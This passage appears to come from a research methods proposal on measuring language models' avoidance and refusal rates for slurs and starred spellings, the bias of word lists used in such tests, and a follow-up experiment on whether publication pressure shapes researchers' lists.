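A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) corrected for this in *JudgeSense*, a study of models that grade other models' work. They gave each model an instruction twice and a reworded version twice, then subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between differently worded ones. They did not interpret results from models that agreed with themselves less than 90 percent of the time, because rewording can't make a very erratic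 model much less consistent. The two attempts at each prompt would allow the same correction here.

The team would start with the full-form copies. The average avoidance rate for the 60 random words estimates E[a], and the average for the 18 HateCheck slurs is the result a test limited to those slurs would give. The difference between the two is that list's bias as a guide to the whole lexicon. The team could repeat the calculation for any other list after testing its words. To measure the effect of spelling, the team would subtract the refusal rate for each starred letter from the rate for the same letter with the full word, then average the differences.

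Even with thousands of prompts, the experiment has only 60 random words, which limits its precision. If the words' avoidance rates varied as much as in the invented example, the margin of error for the estimate of E[a] would be about nine percentage points either way. Adding words would improve precision more than repeating prompts. Models from the same company are not independent either. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that two of their four claims no longer held once they grouped the models by company.

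This experiment would measure the bias of a word list but would not show whether a content norm caused it. To test that, the team could ask researchers to each list 20 words for a study of chatbots, telling a random half that their lists will be published under their names and the other half that only the team will see them. The team could then use the avoidance rates from the first experiment to calculate an average for each group's lists. If the private lists averaged 0.35 and the public lists 0.25, the prospect of publication would have lowered the measured avoidance rate by ten percentage points. Researchers who volunteer for such a study may be less cautious than those who don't, so the true effect could be larger.
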